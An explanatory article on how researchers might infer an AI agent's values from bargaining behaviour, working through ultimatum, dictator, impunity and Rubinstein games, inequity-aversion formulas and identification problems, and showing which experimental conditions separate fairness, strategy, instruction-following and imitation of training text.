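# Inferring AI agents' values from how they bargain

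## Why one offer can have several explanations

An AI agent is a computer program, today usually built on a large language model, that acts for a person or a firm. Some agents bargain to agree prices, buy supplies or settle disputes. Researchers want to know what these agents value, meaning which outcomes they favour across many situations and what they will give up for them. One way to find out is to watch how they bargain. The method comes from experimental economics. Since the early 1980s, economists have had people divide small sums of money under strict rules to judge whether people care about anything beyond their own payoff.

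A choice depends on more than values. An agent that offers half of a sum may care about an even split, be following an instruction, or expect the other side to refuse anything less. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) likewise point out that cooperation can come from concern for the other player, a plan to get something back, or a mistaken belief about the opponent. They therefore treat a preference as a hidden quantity that a researcher has to infer and then test.

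### Two games and a prediction

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a fixed sum of money. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed; otherwise, both get nothing. The dictator game is the same except that the responder cannot reject the offer. In the standard laboratory versions, the players are anonymous strangers, so nobody gives to please a friend or protect a reputation.

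Economists use backward induction, reasoning from the last move to the first, to work out what purely selfish players would do. Suppose the sum is 10 and the proposer can offer only whole units. The responder moves last and gets nothing by refusing, so a selfish responder accepts an offer of 1. A proposer who foresees this has no reason to offer more than 1. A responder offered 0 gets nothing either way and might accept that too, so there is a second solution in which the proposer keeps everything. The dictator game doesn't need backward induction, since a selfish dictator keeps the 10.

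The ultimatum prediction assumes that both players care only about their own money and that each knows this about the other. A selfish proposer who doubts that the responder is selfish has a good reason to offer more than 1.

### How people play

People in ultimatum experiments offer far more than the minimum. Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze ran the first one in 1982 with sums of 4 to 10 German marks. Their proposers offered 36.7 per cent on average, and one responder turned down 1.20 marks out of 4. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found a mean offer of 40.4 per cent and a mean rejection rate of 16.2 per cent. Average offers varied a good deal between groups, with 21 people in Peru offering 26 per cent and 11 people in Japan offering 51 per cent. Between the smallest and largest stakes in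 the data, the share offered fell by less than 6 percentage points.

Responders in the ultimatum game reject only 16 per cent of offers because proposers seldom make low ones. Fehr and Schmidt's *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999) tabulates experiments in which 71 per cent of offers were between 40 and 50 per cent of the sum and fewer than 4 per cent were below 20 per cent. Almost nobody offered more than half. *Social preferences across different populations*, a meta-analysis of the ultimatum and dictator games, reports that most responders reject offers of 20 per cent or less.

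Dictators are less generous as a group and differ more from one another. In one experiment that Fehr and Schmidt cite, about 20 per cent of dictators gave nothing, 60 per cent gave some but less than half, and 20 per cent gave half. In another, roughly 40 per cent gave nothing, 20 per cent gave some but less than half, and 40 per cent gave half. So some people give up money for a more even division even when nobody can punish them for keeping it.

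Researchers have disagreed for decades about why proposers in the ultimatum game offer so much. *Social versus Moral preferences in the Ultimatum Game* (Capraro, 2018) reviews the evidence. Roth and colleagues ran the game in four countries in 1991 and found that the most common offer was the one that earned the proposer the most, given how often responders actually refused, so an entirely selfish proposer could still look generous. But Lin and Sunder later found that 60 per cent of proposers offered more than the payoff-maximising amount, and Henrich and colleagues found that the most common offer was also above that amount in most of 15 small-scale societies. These results don't prove that proposers are unselfish, because a selfish proposer who dislikes risk, or who expects more refusals than really occur, would also offer more than that amount. Based on his own experiment, Capraro attributed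 high offers to a dislike of inequality and, to a lesser extent, to self-interest.

Researchers now have language models play the same games, and some of the results look human. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. Anthropic's models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, offered 40 to 50 per cent in ultimatum games, while the newest OpenAI models in the sample offered less. These offers don't show that the Claude models share a human sense of fairness, because the human average itself reflects a mix of motives, and a model can arrive at 40 or 50 per cent in ways that no human subject does.

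### The rival explanations

A fairness preference is a willingness to give up some of one's own payoff for a fairer division, whatever the other side can do in return, so a person who shares only under threat does not have one. Several motives fit this definition. A proposer may dislike unequal payoffs, or may think that half is the right offer. When Capraro asked 177 people in the United States for the morally right offer, 92 per cent said half. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) models a related motive, universalisation, in which a person judges a rule of conduct by what would happen if everybody followed it. Someone who gives this enough weight never proposes a division that they would reject as responder.

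An agent's stated objective is the goal given in its instructions, such as maximising a client's payoff or reaching a deal that both sides find fair. Human subjects in laboratory experiments usually have no such instructions, but language models nearly always do, and they respond to them. According to the survey of earlier work in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), models tend to reject low offers, much as people do, unless their instructions tell them to act as purely rational maximisers. This finding doesn't show which of the two behaviours, if either, would persist under a third set of instructions.

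Strategic reasoning means choosing an action for the response you expect from the other side. In the ultimatum game, it depends on acceptance beliefs, the proposer's estimates of how likely each possible offer is to be accepted. Strategic reasoning alone does not imply a low or a high offer. In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) tested ten models, including DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. In that reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 considered how little it could offer without risking a refusal. Its most common offer was one rupee, but it often offered much more. Two agents with the same aim can make very different offers if one expects a selfish responder and the other expects an easily offended one.

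These explanations can also operate together. An agent whose instructions are to maximise a client's payoff will need strategic reasoning to carry them out.

A model may also offer 40 or 50 per cent only because that figure usually follows a description of the ultimatum game. Capraro counted over 58,000 search results for the game in 2018, and language models learn from text of this kind. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) put models into a sad or disgusted state before they played as responders, and most of them then rejected more offers, as people do. The paper acknowledges that this similarity may reflect how much has been written about the game and about the effect of emotions on it. If so, the behaviour might not carry over to a negotiation that does not resemble the textbook case.

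The other possible explanation is error. An agent may misread the rules, fail to think one move ahead, or choose unreliably among options that it ranks correctly. Capraro considers this a weak explanation for human proposers, because people who play repeatedly with changing partners do not drift towards the offers predicted for selfish players. In one such experiment, they moved quickly to equal shares. We cannot assume the same of a language model. Affonso faced this problem with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player can cooperate or gain at the other's expense. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 still cooperated about 56 per cent of the time in the tenth and last round, when the other player could no longer retaliate. He reads this as cooperation for its own sake, but grants that the models may not be inclined to apply backward induction there. Abels and colleagues warn that an analyst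 who assumes flawless reasoning will record an agent's mistakes as its preferences.

### A formula for disliking inequality

To compare a fairness preference with its rivals, a researcher has to say exactly what it would make an agent do. The most widely used formula for this comes from Fehr and Schmidt. It describes inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal payoffs. Let *x* be the player's own payoff and *y* the other player's. The player's utility, a number that is higher for outcomes the player likes better, is

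U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

The first term is the player's own money. The second is a penalty for having less than the other player, equal to the gap multiplied by a weight, α. The third is a penalty for having more, equal to the gap multiplied by a different weight, β. For a purely selfish player, α and β are both zero.

Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is between 0 and 1 and no larger than α, since people tend to mind being behind more than being ahead. When a player who is ahead gives away one unit, the player has 1 less and the gap shrinks by 2, because the other side also has 1 more. The smaller gap is worth 2β to the player. At β = 0.5 this gain equals the loss, and above 0.5 the player prefers to keep giving until the shares are equal. A player with a β of 1 would be willing to throw away a unit just to be less far ahead, which Fehr and Schmidt consider implausible.

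The weight α determines which offers a responder rejects. A responder offered a share *s* of a sum of 1 is behind by 1 − 2*s*, so accepting is worth *s* − α(1 − 2*s*). Rejecting is worth 0 because both players then get nothing. The responder therefore accepts when *s* is at least α/(1 + 2α), which is a third of the sum when α = 1 and four ninths when α = 4.

Because the formula is linear, it predicts that a dictator gives half if β is above 0.5 and nothing if β is below 0.5, but many real dictators give something in between. Fehr and Schmidt point out that a curved penalty would solve this. Refusals are also ambiguous. Capraro cites experiments in which some people rejected low ultimatum offers but gave nothing as dictators. This looks more like spite, a wish not to be outdone, than a wish for equality.

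### One offer of 5, worked through

In this example, a proposer divides a sum of 10 and believes that the responder will accept an offer of 1 with probability 0.1, 2 with probability 0.25, 3 with probability 0.5, 4 with probability 0.8, and 5 for certain. An offer of 0 is sure to fail. The table compares a selfish proposer with one whose β is 0.6.

| Offer | Believed chance of acceptance | Proposer keeps, if accepted | Selfish: expected payoff | β = 0.6: utility if accepted | β = 0.6: expected utility |
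|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 9 | 0.9 | 4.2 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 8 | 2.0 | 4.4 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 7 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 2.30 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 6 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 3.84 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.00 |

The selfish proposer multiplies what it would keep by the chance that its offer is accepted. Offering 4 gives an expected 6 × 0.8 = 4.8, and offering 5 gives 5 × 1 = 5.0, so it offers 5. It would keep less if it offered more, since an offer of 5 is already certain to be accepted.

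The second proposer first subtracts the penalty for being ahead. If the responder accepts 4, the proposer keeps 6, which is 2 more than the responder gets, so its utility is 6 − 0.6 × 2 = 4.8. Multiplying that by 0.8 gives 3.84, which is less than the 5 it gets from an equal split, so it also offers 5.

An agent with no settled preference of its own may be instructed to seek a fair deal. If it takes "fair" to mean equal, it offers 5 without considering the probabilities. An agent instructed instead to get as much as possible for its client does the same calculation as the selfish proposer and arrives at 5 as well. A model that has merely learned from its training text that people tend to offer half also offers 5.

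The offer reveals almost nothing about β here. The expected utility of offering 4 is 0.8 × (6 − 2β), or 4.8 − 1.6β, which is below 5 for every β that Fehr and Schmidt allow, and lower offers do worse. α has no effect, because a proposer who offers 5 or less never ends up with less than the responder. Seeing an offer of 5 in a thousand repetitions of this game would tell an observer no more about β than seeing it once.

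The two versions' agreement depends heavily on the proposer's beliefs. If the proposer thought an offer of 4 would succeed with probability 0.9, the selfish version would expect 5.4 from it and switch to offering 4. The version with β = 0.6 would expect 4.32 and keep offering 5. The selfish version switches when the probability rises above five sixths, only slightly more than the 0.8 in the example.

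Published estimates have the same problem. Fehr and Schmidt inferred the distribution of β among people largely from ultimatum offers, so they had to make assumptions about what proposers expect. They assumed that 30 per cent of responders accept any offer, 30 per cent require at least a quarter of the sum, 30 per cent at least a third and 10 per cent at least four ninths, and that proposers know this. A selfish proposer then does best by offering a third, which nine in ten responders accept. The expected payoff is 0.6 of the sum, compared with 0.56 for offering four ninths, which everyone accepts. On these assumptions nobody with a β below 0.5 offers half, so Fehr and Schmidt assigned a β of 0.6 to the 40 per cent of people who do. If those people held the more pessimistic beliefs in the example above, all of them could be selfish.

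*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) applies this kind of inference to language models. It uses sums between 2 and 10, repeats each set-up 100 times, and estimates β from the model's average offer. The repetitions make the average more precise, but they cannot show how much of it comes from a dislike of being ahead and how much from an expectation that low offers will be rejected.

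The difference matters when the responder loses the power to refuse, as in the dictator game. The selfish proposer now keeps all 10. The proposer with β = 0.6 still gives 5, because keeping everything would be worth only 10 − 0.6 × 10 = 4 to it. *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (Chan, Riché and Clifton, 2023) therefore treats a positive offer in a one-off dictator game as a sign of something besides self-interest, provided that the proposer understands that the game is one-off. The agent instructed to be fair also gives 5, but only while those instructions stand. If it were told instead to maximise its client's payoff, it would keep the whole sum. Outside the laboratory, the responder might be a small supplier with a single customer. That supplier could not tell which of these agents it was facing from a record of fair deals with suppliers who were free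 to walk away.

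## What choices alone cannot settle

An offer of 5 can suit a selfish proposer as well as a fair one. This creates an identification problem, meaning that the data might not single out one explanation or parameter value, however much is collected. Explanations that predict the same choices in the situations observed are observationally equivalent, and collecting more of those choices cannot distinguish them. A researcher can check for this problem on paper before choosing a sample size or running any games.

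### Six kinds of proposer

*Identification of decision rules in experiments on simple games* (Manski, 2002) applied this check to the ultimatum game. A proposer's choices depend on both preferences and expectations, so choices alone reveal neither. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) illustrates this with six types of proposer, each combining one of two aims with one of three beliefs. Selfish proposers maximise their own expected payoff. Fair proposers maximise the expected product of the two players' payoffs, which Manski describes as caring equally about both. The table gives the share of the sum that each type offers.

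| Believed chance of acceptance | Selfish proposer offers | Fair proposer offers |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 1/2 for an offer of nothing to 1 for an even split | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Rises from 0 for an offer of nothing to 1 for an even split | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Rises from 0 for an offer of nothing to 1 for an offer of everything | 1/2 | 2/3 |

In the bottom row, the proposer believes that an offer of a share *s* succeeds with probability *s*. The selfish proposer keeps 1 − *s* if the offer succeeds, so its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *s*), which is highest when *s* is one half. The fair proposer values the product of the two shares, *s*(1 − *s*). Multiplying that by the probability of acceptance gives *s*²(1 − *s*), which is highest when *s* is two thirds.

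Four of the six types offer half. An offer of a quarter would show that the proposer is selfish, and an offer of two thirds that it is fair, but only because the list of types is so short. Without the list, a selfish proposer could offer any amount short of the whole sum, provided it is sure that the responder will accept that amount and refuse anything less. No such offer therefore counts against selfishness. A low offer does count against one kind of fairness. If a fair proposer believes that a higher offer is never less likely to be accepted, then raising its offer towards half increases the product without adding risk, so it never offers less than half.

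Economists usually close the gap by assuming rational expectations, meaning that proposers know how often responders accept each offer. Fehr and Schmidt relied on an assumption like this to estimate β. Manski finds it implausible, because a proposer who wants to learn the true acceptance rates faces the same shortage of data as the economist. *Inferring decision processes from economic experiments* adds that the assumption can be circular. If an experiment is meant to find out which types of people exist and in what proportions, assuming rational expectations means assuming that the subjects already know the answer. The paper's alternative method for games of proposal and response drops the assumption. It generally cannot determine the exact proportions, but it puts informative bounds on them.

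A wrong assumption about beliefs can even reverse a conclusion. Manski gives an example from education, where economists infer from young people's choices how much they care about future earnings. If young people ignore their own ability when they estimate what a degree would earn them, an economist who assumes they consider it may conclude that they don't care about earnings at all. Estimates of β from ultimatum offers can be wrong for the same reason.

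Manski's argument assumes that proposers correctly maximise expected utility given what they believe. The two unknowns are then their preferences and their beliefs, and a researcher who learns one can work out something about the other. Researchers can ask proposers how likely they think offers are to be accepted, as Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest (2008) did in *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population*. They can also use a game in which beliefs about acceptance don't affect the choice, such as the dictator game.

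### Goals and decision procedures

The problem is harder if the agent may also choose badly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied it for inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer an agent's goals from its behaviour. They describe an agent as a reward function, which scores what the agent might do in each situation, and a planner, which turns those scores into behaviour. All the agent's skill, biases and blunders belong to the planner. An observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together.

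Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows exactly how the agent would behave in every situation. Even then, for any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that would produce that behaviour from that reward function. The proof simply uses a planner that produces the same behaviour whatever reward function it receives. A complete record of what an agent would do therefore cannot rule out any goal unless the observer assumes something about how the agent plans.

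Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits, cannot by itself settle what an agent values. Armstrong and Mindermann treat an explanation as a pair, the agent's goals and its way of choosing, and measure the pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. By this measure, some absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits, because they need little more than a description of the behaviour itself. Suppose an agent always offers half. It may have no goals and simply follow the rule "offer half". It may value only doing whatever it in fact does. Or it may dislike doing exactly that and always choose what it likes least. Simplicity also fails to separate a sensible account from its opposite. An agent that wants equality and pursues it well behaves just like one that hates equality and always acts against its own goals, and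 the second description is hardly longer than the first.

The result covers only programming languages that can express a few basic operations briefly, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the account a human judge would find reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones. They point out that such an account needs a lot of detail, for instance to explain why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. But a complicated account may still be the shortest way to generate complicated behaviour, in which case simplicity would favour it. Even then, simplicity could not rule out the mirror-image pair, because it is always about as short as the original.

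The explanation that an agent "has no goals and follows the rule" is much more plausible for a language model than for a person. A model may offer half because that figure usually follows a description of the game in its training text.

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice holds a full house, and Bob can beat it only if he has both of the remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing with great confidence. Alice calls his bet. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he holds the tens. Her call fits either of these opposite goals, depending on what she believes about Bob's hand. They note that in practice we could tell which goal she has by watching her in other circumstances, such as when she already knew Bob's hand. This works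 only because we assume that Alice generally acts to get what she wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for assumptions of this kind, about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People often agree about one another's motives, so they must share some of these assumptions. Researchers who infer the values of software agents have to write theirs down. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Their method starts from a fixed list of values for the domain and treats each agent's priorities as a weighted sum of those values. With these restrictions the method can estimate the weights, but it cannot detect a value missing from the list. They test it on simulations of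 firefighting and of route choice in a road network.

### How much weak restrictions can buy

Some useful assumptions are much weaker than a full formula for utility. In *Nonparametric Utility Theory in Strategic Settings*, Castillo, Cross and Freer assume only one thing about preferences, that a player welcomes any change that leaves neither side with less money and gives that player at least as much of the gain as the other. Selfish players have these preferences, which the paper calls quasi-monotone, and so do players with Fehr and Schmidt's inequity aversion. Castillo and colleagues also assume that proposers expect responders to have quasi-monotone preferences, so proposers never think a change that every such responder would welcome makes acceptance less likely. Proposers' beliefs need not be accurate.

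This is enough to rule out some patterns of offers. In the experiment, 83 students played nine ultimatum games in which a dollar for the responder cost the proposer anything from 20 cents to 5 dollars. In one game the proposer had 48 dollars and each dollar given cost 2. In another the proposer had 24 dollars and each dollar given cost 50 cents. Suppose someone keeps 8 and gives 20 in the expensive game, then keeps 20 and gives 8 in the cheap one. In each game, they could have afforded the other division with money left over. No quasi-monotone preference, combined with any belief that the assumptions allow, can explain both choices. The general rule is the generalised axiom of revealed preference, which forbids a chain of choices from looping back like this.

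Of the 83 proposers, 69 never broke the rule and another nine broke it only by a tiny margin. The test was demanding, since a proposer choosing at random would have failed it about 90 per cent of the time. As responders, the students also said in advance which of 13 possible offers they would accept in each game. Their answers fitted quasi-monotone preferences completely in 65 per cent of cases, and 90 per cent of the students were inconsistent in at most five of their 117 decisions.

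A proposer who passes the test has a stable ranking of the available offers, but that ranking depends partly on how likely the proposer thinks each offer is to be accepted. Both a fair proposer and a selfish one who fears refusal would therefore pass. Castillo and colleagues accept that even infinitely many such experiments would not recover a proposer's full preferences. The test can still reveal error. If an AI agent failed it badly, there would be little point in asking whether its offers expressed fairness or strategy, because on these assumptions no stable preference could have produced them. Responders' choices reveal more about their preferences because a responder knows the outcome of each answer. In this experiment, 31 of the 83 students accepted every offer in every game, as selfish players would, and the other 52 turned down at least one.

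### Equal division from strategy

In some games, a selfish proposer offers about half even when it correctly expects the other player to be selfish too. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) analyses two players who take turns proposing how to divide a sum of 1. The player who receives a proposal can accept it or refuse and continue bargaining, and there is no fixed last round. Delay leaves both players worse off. In the best-known version, each player has a discount factor, *d*, which is the value now of receiving 1 unit a round later. A player with a *d* of 0.9 values 0.9 now the same as 1 in the next round.

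Let *x* be the share that player 1 keeps when it is player 1's turn to propose, and *y* the share that player 2 keeps when it is player 2's turn. A selfish proposer leaves the other side just enough to make refusal pointless. If player 2 refuses, it can get *y* in the next round, which is worth *d*₂*y* now, so player 1 must leave it that much: 1 − *x* = *d*₂*y*. By the same reasoning, 1 − *y* = *d*₁*x*. Solving the two equations gives player 1, who moves first, a share of

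x = (1 − d₂) / (1 − d₁d₂)

When both discount factors are 0.99, player 1 keeps 0.5025 of the sum and offers 0.4975. Neither player cares about fairness, but they split the sum almost evenly because they are equally patient and lose little by waiting. With discount factors of 0.9 for player 1 and 0.8 for player 2, player 1 keeps 0.714. If they exchange discount factors, making player 1 the less patient one, its share falls to 0.357. If player 2's discount factor is zero, so that it places no value on a later deal, player 1 keeps everything, which is the textbook prediction for the ultimatum game.

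Small changes in the rules can alter these shares. Rubinstein shows that if each round of delay costs a player a fixed amount instead of a fraction of the sum, a first mover with the lower cost takes the whole sum. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2015) lets both players publicly commit to a share before each round. When the game can last many rounds and commitment costs almost nothing, the advantage passes to the second mover. With a common discount factor of 0.8, the first mover then gets 0.444 of the sum instead of 0.556, although at 0.99 the split stays close to even in both versions. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (Busch and Wen, 1995) shows that if what the players earn while they disagree depends on a further game between them, patient and fully rational players may reach any of several outcomes, some of them after wasteful delay. A researcher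 therefore has to specify who moves when, what delay costs and what happens while the players disagree before claiming that strategic reasoning predicts an even split.

People do not follow Rubinstein's model exactly. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* gave players unequal discount factors and found that learning, rationality and fairness all affected the outcome. A model of players who adjust short-sightedly from one period to the next predicted the direction in which opening proposals departed from the previous agreement, but it could explain the size of those departures only with an added bias towards refusing unequal offers.

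Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) sets out four conditions, or axioms, that a bargaining solution should meet, without modelling offers and counter-offers. The solution should waste nothing and treat players in identical positions alike. It should not depend on the units used to measure utility, nor change when an option that was not chosen is removed. Only one solution meets all four conditions, and it maximises the product of the players' gains over their fallbacks, meaning what each would get without a deal.

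Suppose two players divide 10, utility is simply money, and one of them has a fallback of 2 while the other has none. If the player with the fallback receives *x*, Nash's solution maximises (*x* − 2)(10 − *x*), which is largest when *x* is 6, so the players get 6 and 4. Without the fallback they would get 5 each, and the product being maximised would be the same one that Manski's fair proposer cares about, so a 5–5 deal could reflect either equal bargaining positions or a concern for both sides. Adding the fallback only partly separates these explanations. Someone who thinks fairness means equal payoffs still proposes 5 and 5, but someone who thinks it means equal gains proposes 6 and 4, as Nash's solution does.

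### Tabulating the predictions

The practical remedy is to write down what each explanation predicts in each planned condition before collecting any data. In *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*, Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006) had subjects play 16 games, varying the payoff parameters so that the leading decision rules implied very different guesses. The subjects' guesses, and records of which parameters they looked up, indicated that most of them understood the games and tried to maximise their payoffs. Many went wrong because they oversimplified how others would decide. If the rules had implied similar guesses, these mistakes might have looked like unusual preferences. In *An empirical model of non-equilibrium behavior in games*, Kline (2018) gave conditions under which such data can identify the decision rules in use, even when people differ from one another and one person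 reasons in several ways.

The table below does this for an AI proposer. The proposer has instructions to seek a fair deal unless the heading gives different ones. The selfish row applies the pessimistic beliefs from the example with a sum of 10 to the same shares of 100.

| Explanation | Ultimatum game, sum of 10 | Ultimatum game, sum of 100, offers in tens | Dictator game, sum of 10 | Dictator game, sum of 10, told to maximise its own payoff |
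|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness preference (β = 0.6) that instructions do not change | 5 | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| Selfish whatever its instructions, and expects low offers to fail | 5 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Does what its instructions ask | 5 | 50 | 5 | 0 |
| Repeats the figure that usually follows a description of the ultimatum game | 5 | 50 | No prediction | No prediction |

All four explanations in the table predict the same choice in each ultimatum game, so a researcher who wants to tell them apart should drop those games, or keep one only to check that the agent understands the rules. Varying the stakes adds nothing here, although it looks like a more thorough test. The dictator games are discriminating conditions, versions of the game in which rival explanations predict different choices, and a researcher needs both to tell the fair, the selfish and the obedient agent apart.

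The blanks in the bottom row show that this explanation is unfinished. Human dictators give anything from nothing to half, so text about the dictator game contains no single figure to repeat. Anyone who favours this explanation must fill in the blanks before the experiment, since otherwise any result can be made to fit it. Each row also depends on the beliefs and assumptions written into it, so a selfish agent that expected responders to accept anything would need its own row. Adding columns could not separate the fair agent from Armstrong and Mindermann's mirror image, which hates equality and always does what it likes least, because the two behave identically in every situation. The researcher has to exclude the mirror image by assuming that agents usually choose what they rank highest.

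A likelihood ratio measures how much a choice favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of the choice under the first explanation divided by its probability under the second. Suppose that an agent in the ultimatum game can only propose an equal split or try to keep everything, and that each explanation allows for an error 10 per cent of the time. The fair and selfish explanations both predict an equal split. If the agent proposes one, the ratio is 0.9/0.9, or 1. If it tries to keep everything, the ratio is 0.1/0.1, also 1. The ratio stays at 1 however often the game is repeated, so even a thousand rounds would not help distinguish the two explanations.

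In the dictator game, only the fair explanation predicts an equal split. One equal split gives a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.1, or 9, in favour of that explanation, so a researcher who began by thinking the two explanations equally likely should now put the odds at 9 to 1. Three equal splits in a row would make the odds 729 to 1, and each selfish choice would divide them by 9.

These figures depend on the assumed error rate. At 30 per cent, a single equal split gives a ratio of only about 2.3. The true rate is usually unknown, and a weak preference can look much like carelessness. Multiplying the ratios also assumes that errors are independent across choices. A language model that misreads a particular description of the dictator game may misread it every time. Twenty equal splits with the same wording would then provide little more evidence than one.

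## Changing the rules so that fairness and strategy predict different offers

The dictator game separates a fair proposer from a selfish one by removing the selfish one's reason to be generous. Other changes to the ultimatum game can do the same while keeping more of the original game. Economists have tried most of these changes on people and have often found that some detail of the procedure also changed the offers.

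### Removing the veto

If proposers offered half purely out of fairness, they would offer the same amount whether or not the responder could refuse. Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994), in *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*, tested this by running the ultimatum game and the dictator game, in which the responder cannot refuse, with and without real pay. When they paid the players, outcomes in the two games differed significantly, so fairness alone could not explain the ultimatum offers. According to Cooper and Kagel (2009), in *Other Regarding Preferences*, the most common offer fell from half to nothing, though a cluster of equal splits remained. The fall was smaller in the dictator game with 10 dollars, where the most common gift was 3 dollars, according to Bolton, Katok and Zwick (1998), in *Dictator game giving*.

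Doubling the sum did not affect these results, but paying the players did. When players were not paid, Forsythe and colleagues could not reproduce their own ultimatum results. Nobody pays a language model the money it divides, so a researcher should check that a model's offers can be reproduced before comparing them across games.

Dictators also react to things unrelated to the veto. The instructions used by Forsythe and colleagues described the money as "provisionally allocated" to each pair, and Hoffman and colleagues suspected this wording made the money seem jointly owned. In 1994 they ran a version in which the experimenter could not tell who gave what. Two thirds of those dictators gave nothing and fewer than 6 per cent gave half. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that giving depends heavily on what other people will know. But Bolton and colleagues compared observed with anonymous dictators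 under nearly identical instructions and found no detectable difference. They thought differences in the written instructions better explained why the earlier studies disagreed.

The available options also affect how much people give. Bolton and colleagues let one group choose among six divisions of 10 dollars, and 56 per cent gave nothing while 15 per cent gave half. Another group could give only half or nothing, and 93 per cent of them gave nothing. A person in the second group who wanted to give 2 dollars had to round up to 5 or down to 0, and nearly everybody rounded down. A test that offers an AI agent only a "fair" and a "selfish" option would make moderately generous agents look selfish.

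In another version, each dictator divided one dollar with each of ten people. Dictators gave about as much in total as in a single game for 10 dollars, but 13 of the 25 gave some recipients more than others, with no obvious pattern. Bolton and colleagues concluded that people decide how much to give away over the whole session. If a researcher runs ten games with a language model in one conversation, the model's tenth choice may depend on the first nine. Running each game in a new conversation avoids this.

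Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a standard dictator game shows only whether β, the weight on being ahead, is above or below one half. In *A Within-Subject Analysis of Other-Regarding Preferences*, Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2006) measured β more finely. Their dictators made 21 choices between a fixed unequal outcome, 20 dollars for themselves and nothing for the other player, and an equal outcome of *x* dollars each, with *x* running from 0 to 20. The unequal outcome is worth 20 − 20β to a dictator and the equal one is worth *x*, so the value of *x* at which a dictator switches gives β = 1 − *x*/20. Someone who switches at 12 has a β of 0.4, and 62 per cent of dictators in this experiment switched at 12 or below. The method also helps detect careless answers, since nobody with stable preferences should switch back and forth. Blanco and colleagues dropped 11 of their 72 subjects for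 having no single switching point here or no clear threshold as responders.

### Weakening the veto

Removing the veto leaves the responder with nothing to do, which could itself change how a proposer sees the situation. In an impunity game, the responder can still refuse, but it loses only its own share and the proposer keeps the rest. If proposers make high offers in the ultimatum game because they fear punishment, those offers should disappear here too.

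Bolton and colleagues describe a 1995 experiment in which Bolton and Zwick tested this. Proposers chose between an equal split of $4 and an unequal one that gave the responder between $0.20 and $1.80. One group played an ultimatum game. A second group played the same game, but the experimenter could not observe them, to test whether proposers were generous only to avoid looking greedy. A third group played the impunity game while the experimenter could observe them. Each group had ten proposers and ten responders, who played ten rounds and never met the same partner more than once. The table gives the share of games in the last five rounds in which the proposer chose the unequal split and the responder accepted it, as theory predicts for selfish players.

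| Version | Games played as predicted for selfish players |
|---|---|
| Ultimatum game, observed | 30% |
| Ultimatum game, unobserved | 46% |
| Impunity game, observed | 100% |

Removing the threat of punishment mattered far more than removing the observer. Despite the 100 per cent figure, these proposers may still have cared about fairness. They could choose only between two divisions, and even the least generous choices gave responders 25 per cent of the session's money. If people decide how much to give over the whole session, many may have felt that they had given enough.

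Another flaw in the rules was that a responder could also refuse an equal split, which did cost the proposer money, so only the unequal split was safe. *Bounded Rationality in Bargaining Games* reports a replication in which proposers behaved as if responders would often refuse an equal split, though almost nobody does. Neither selfishness nor existing models of fairness could explain this, even with an allowance for errors. The paper suggests that people failed to predict a response only one step ahead and fell back on rules of thumb. An impunity game for an AI agent should therefore let the proposer keep its share of any split, even if the responder refuses, and include more than two possible splits.

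A partial veto falls between the two games. In *Revealing Preferences for Fairness in Ultimatum Bargaining*, Andreoni, Castillo and Petrie (2005) had proposers choose how to divide each of ten 25-cent coins. In the standard version, the responder accepted or refused all ten. In the partial version, the responder chose how many coins to divide, and both players lost the rest. Each version had 24 proposers and 24 responders, who played 20 rounds. Proposers offered between 2 and 7 cents per coin 86 times out of 480 in the partial version and 35 times in the standard one. Andreoni and colleagues think low offers became more attractive because responders often shrank the sum instead of destroying it. But the partial veto also let responders punish mildly unfair offers that they would otherwise have accepted, and offers of 12 or 13 cents, about half of each coin, rose from 131 to 160.

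### A responder who accepts anything positive

The researcher can also leave the veto in place and tell the proposer how the responder will use it. If the proposer knows that the responder will accept any positive amount, the risk of rejection no longer explains a high offer. In the example with a sum of 10, the selfish proposer now offers 1 and keeps 9. The proposer with β = 0.6 would value that outcome at 9 − 0.6 × 8 = 4.2, less than the 5 it gets from an equal split, so it still offers 5.

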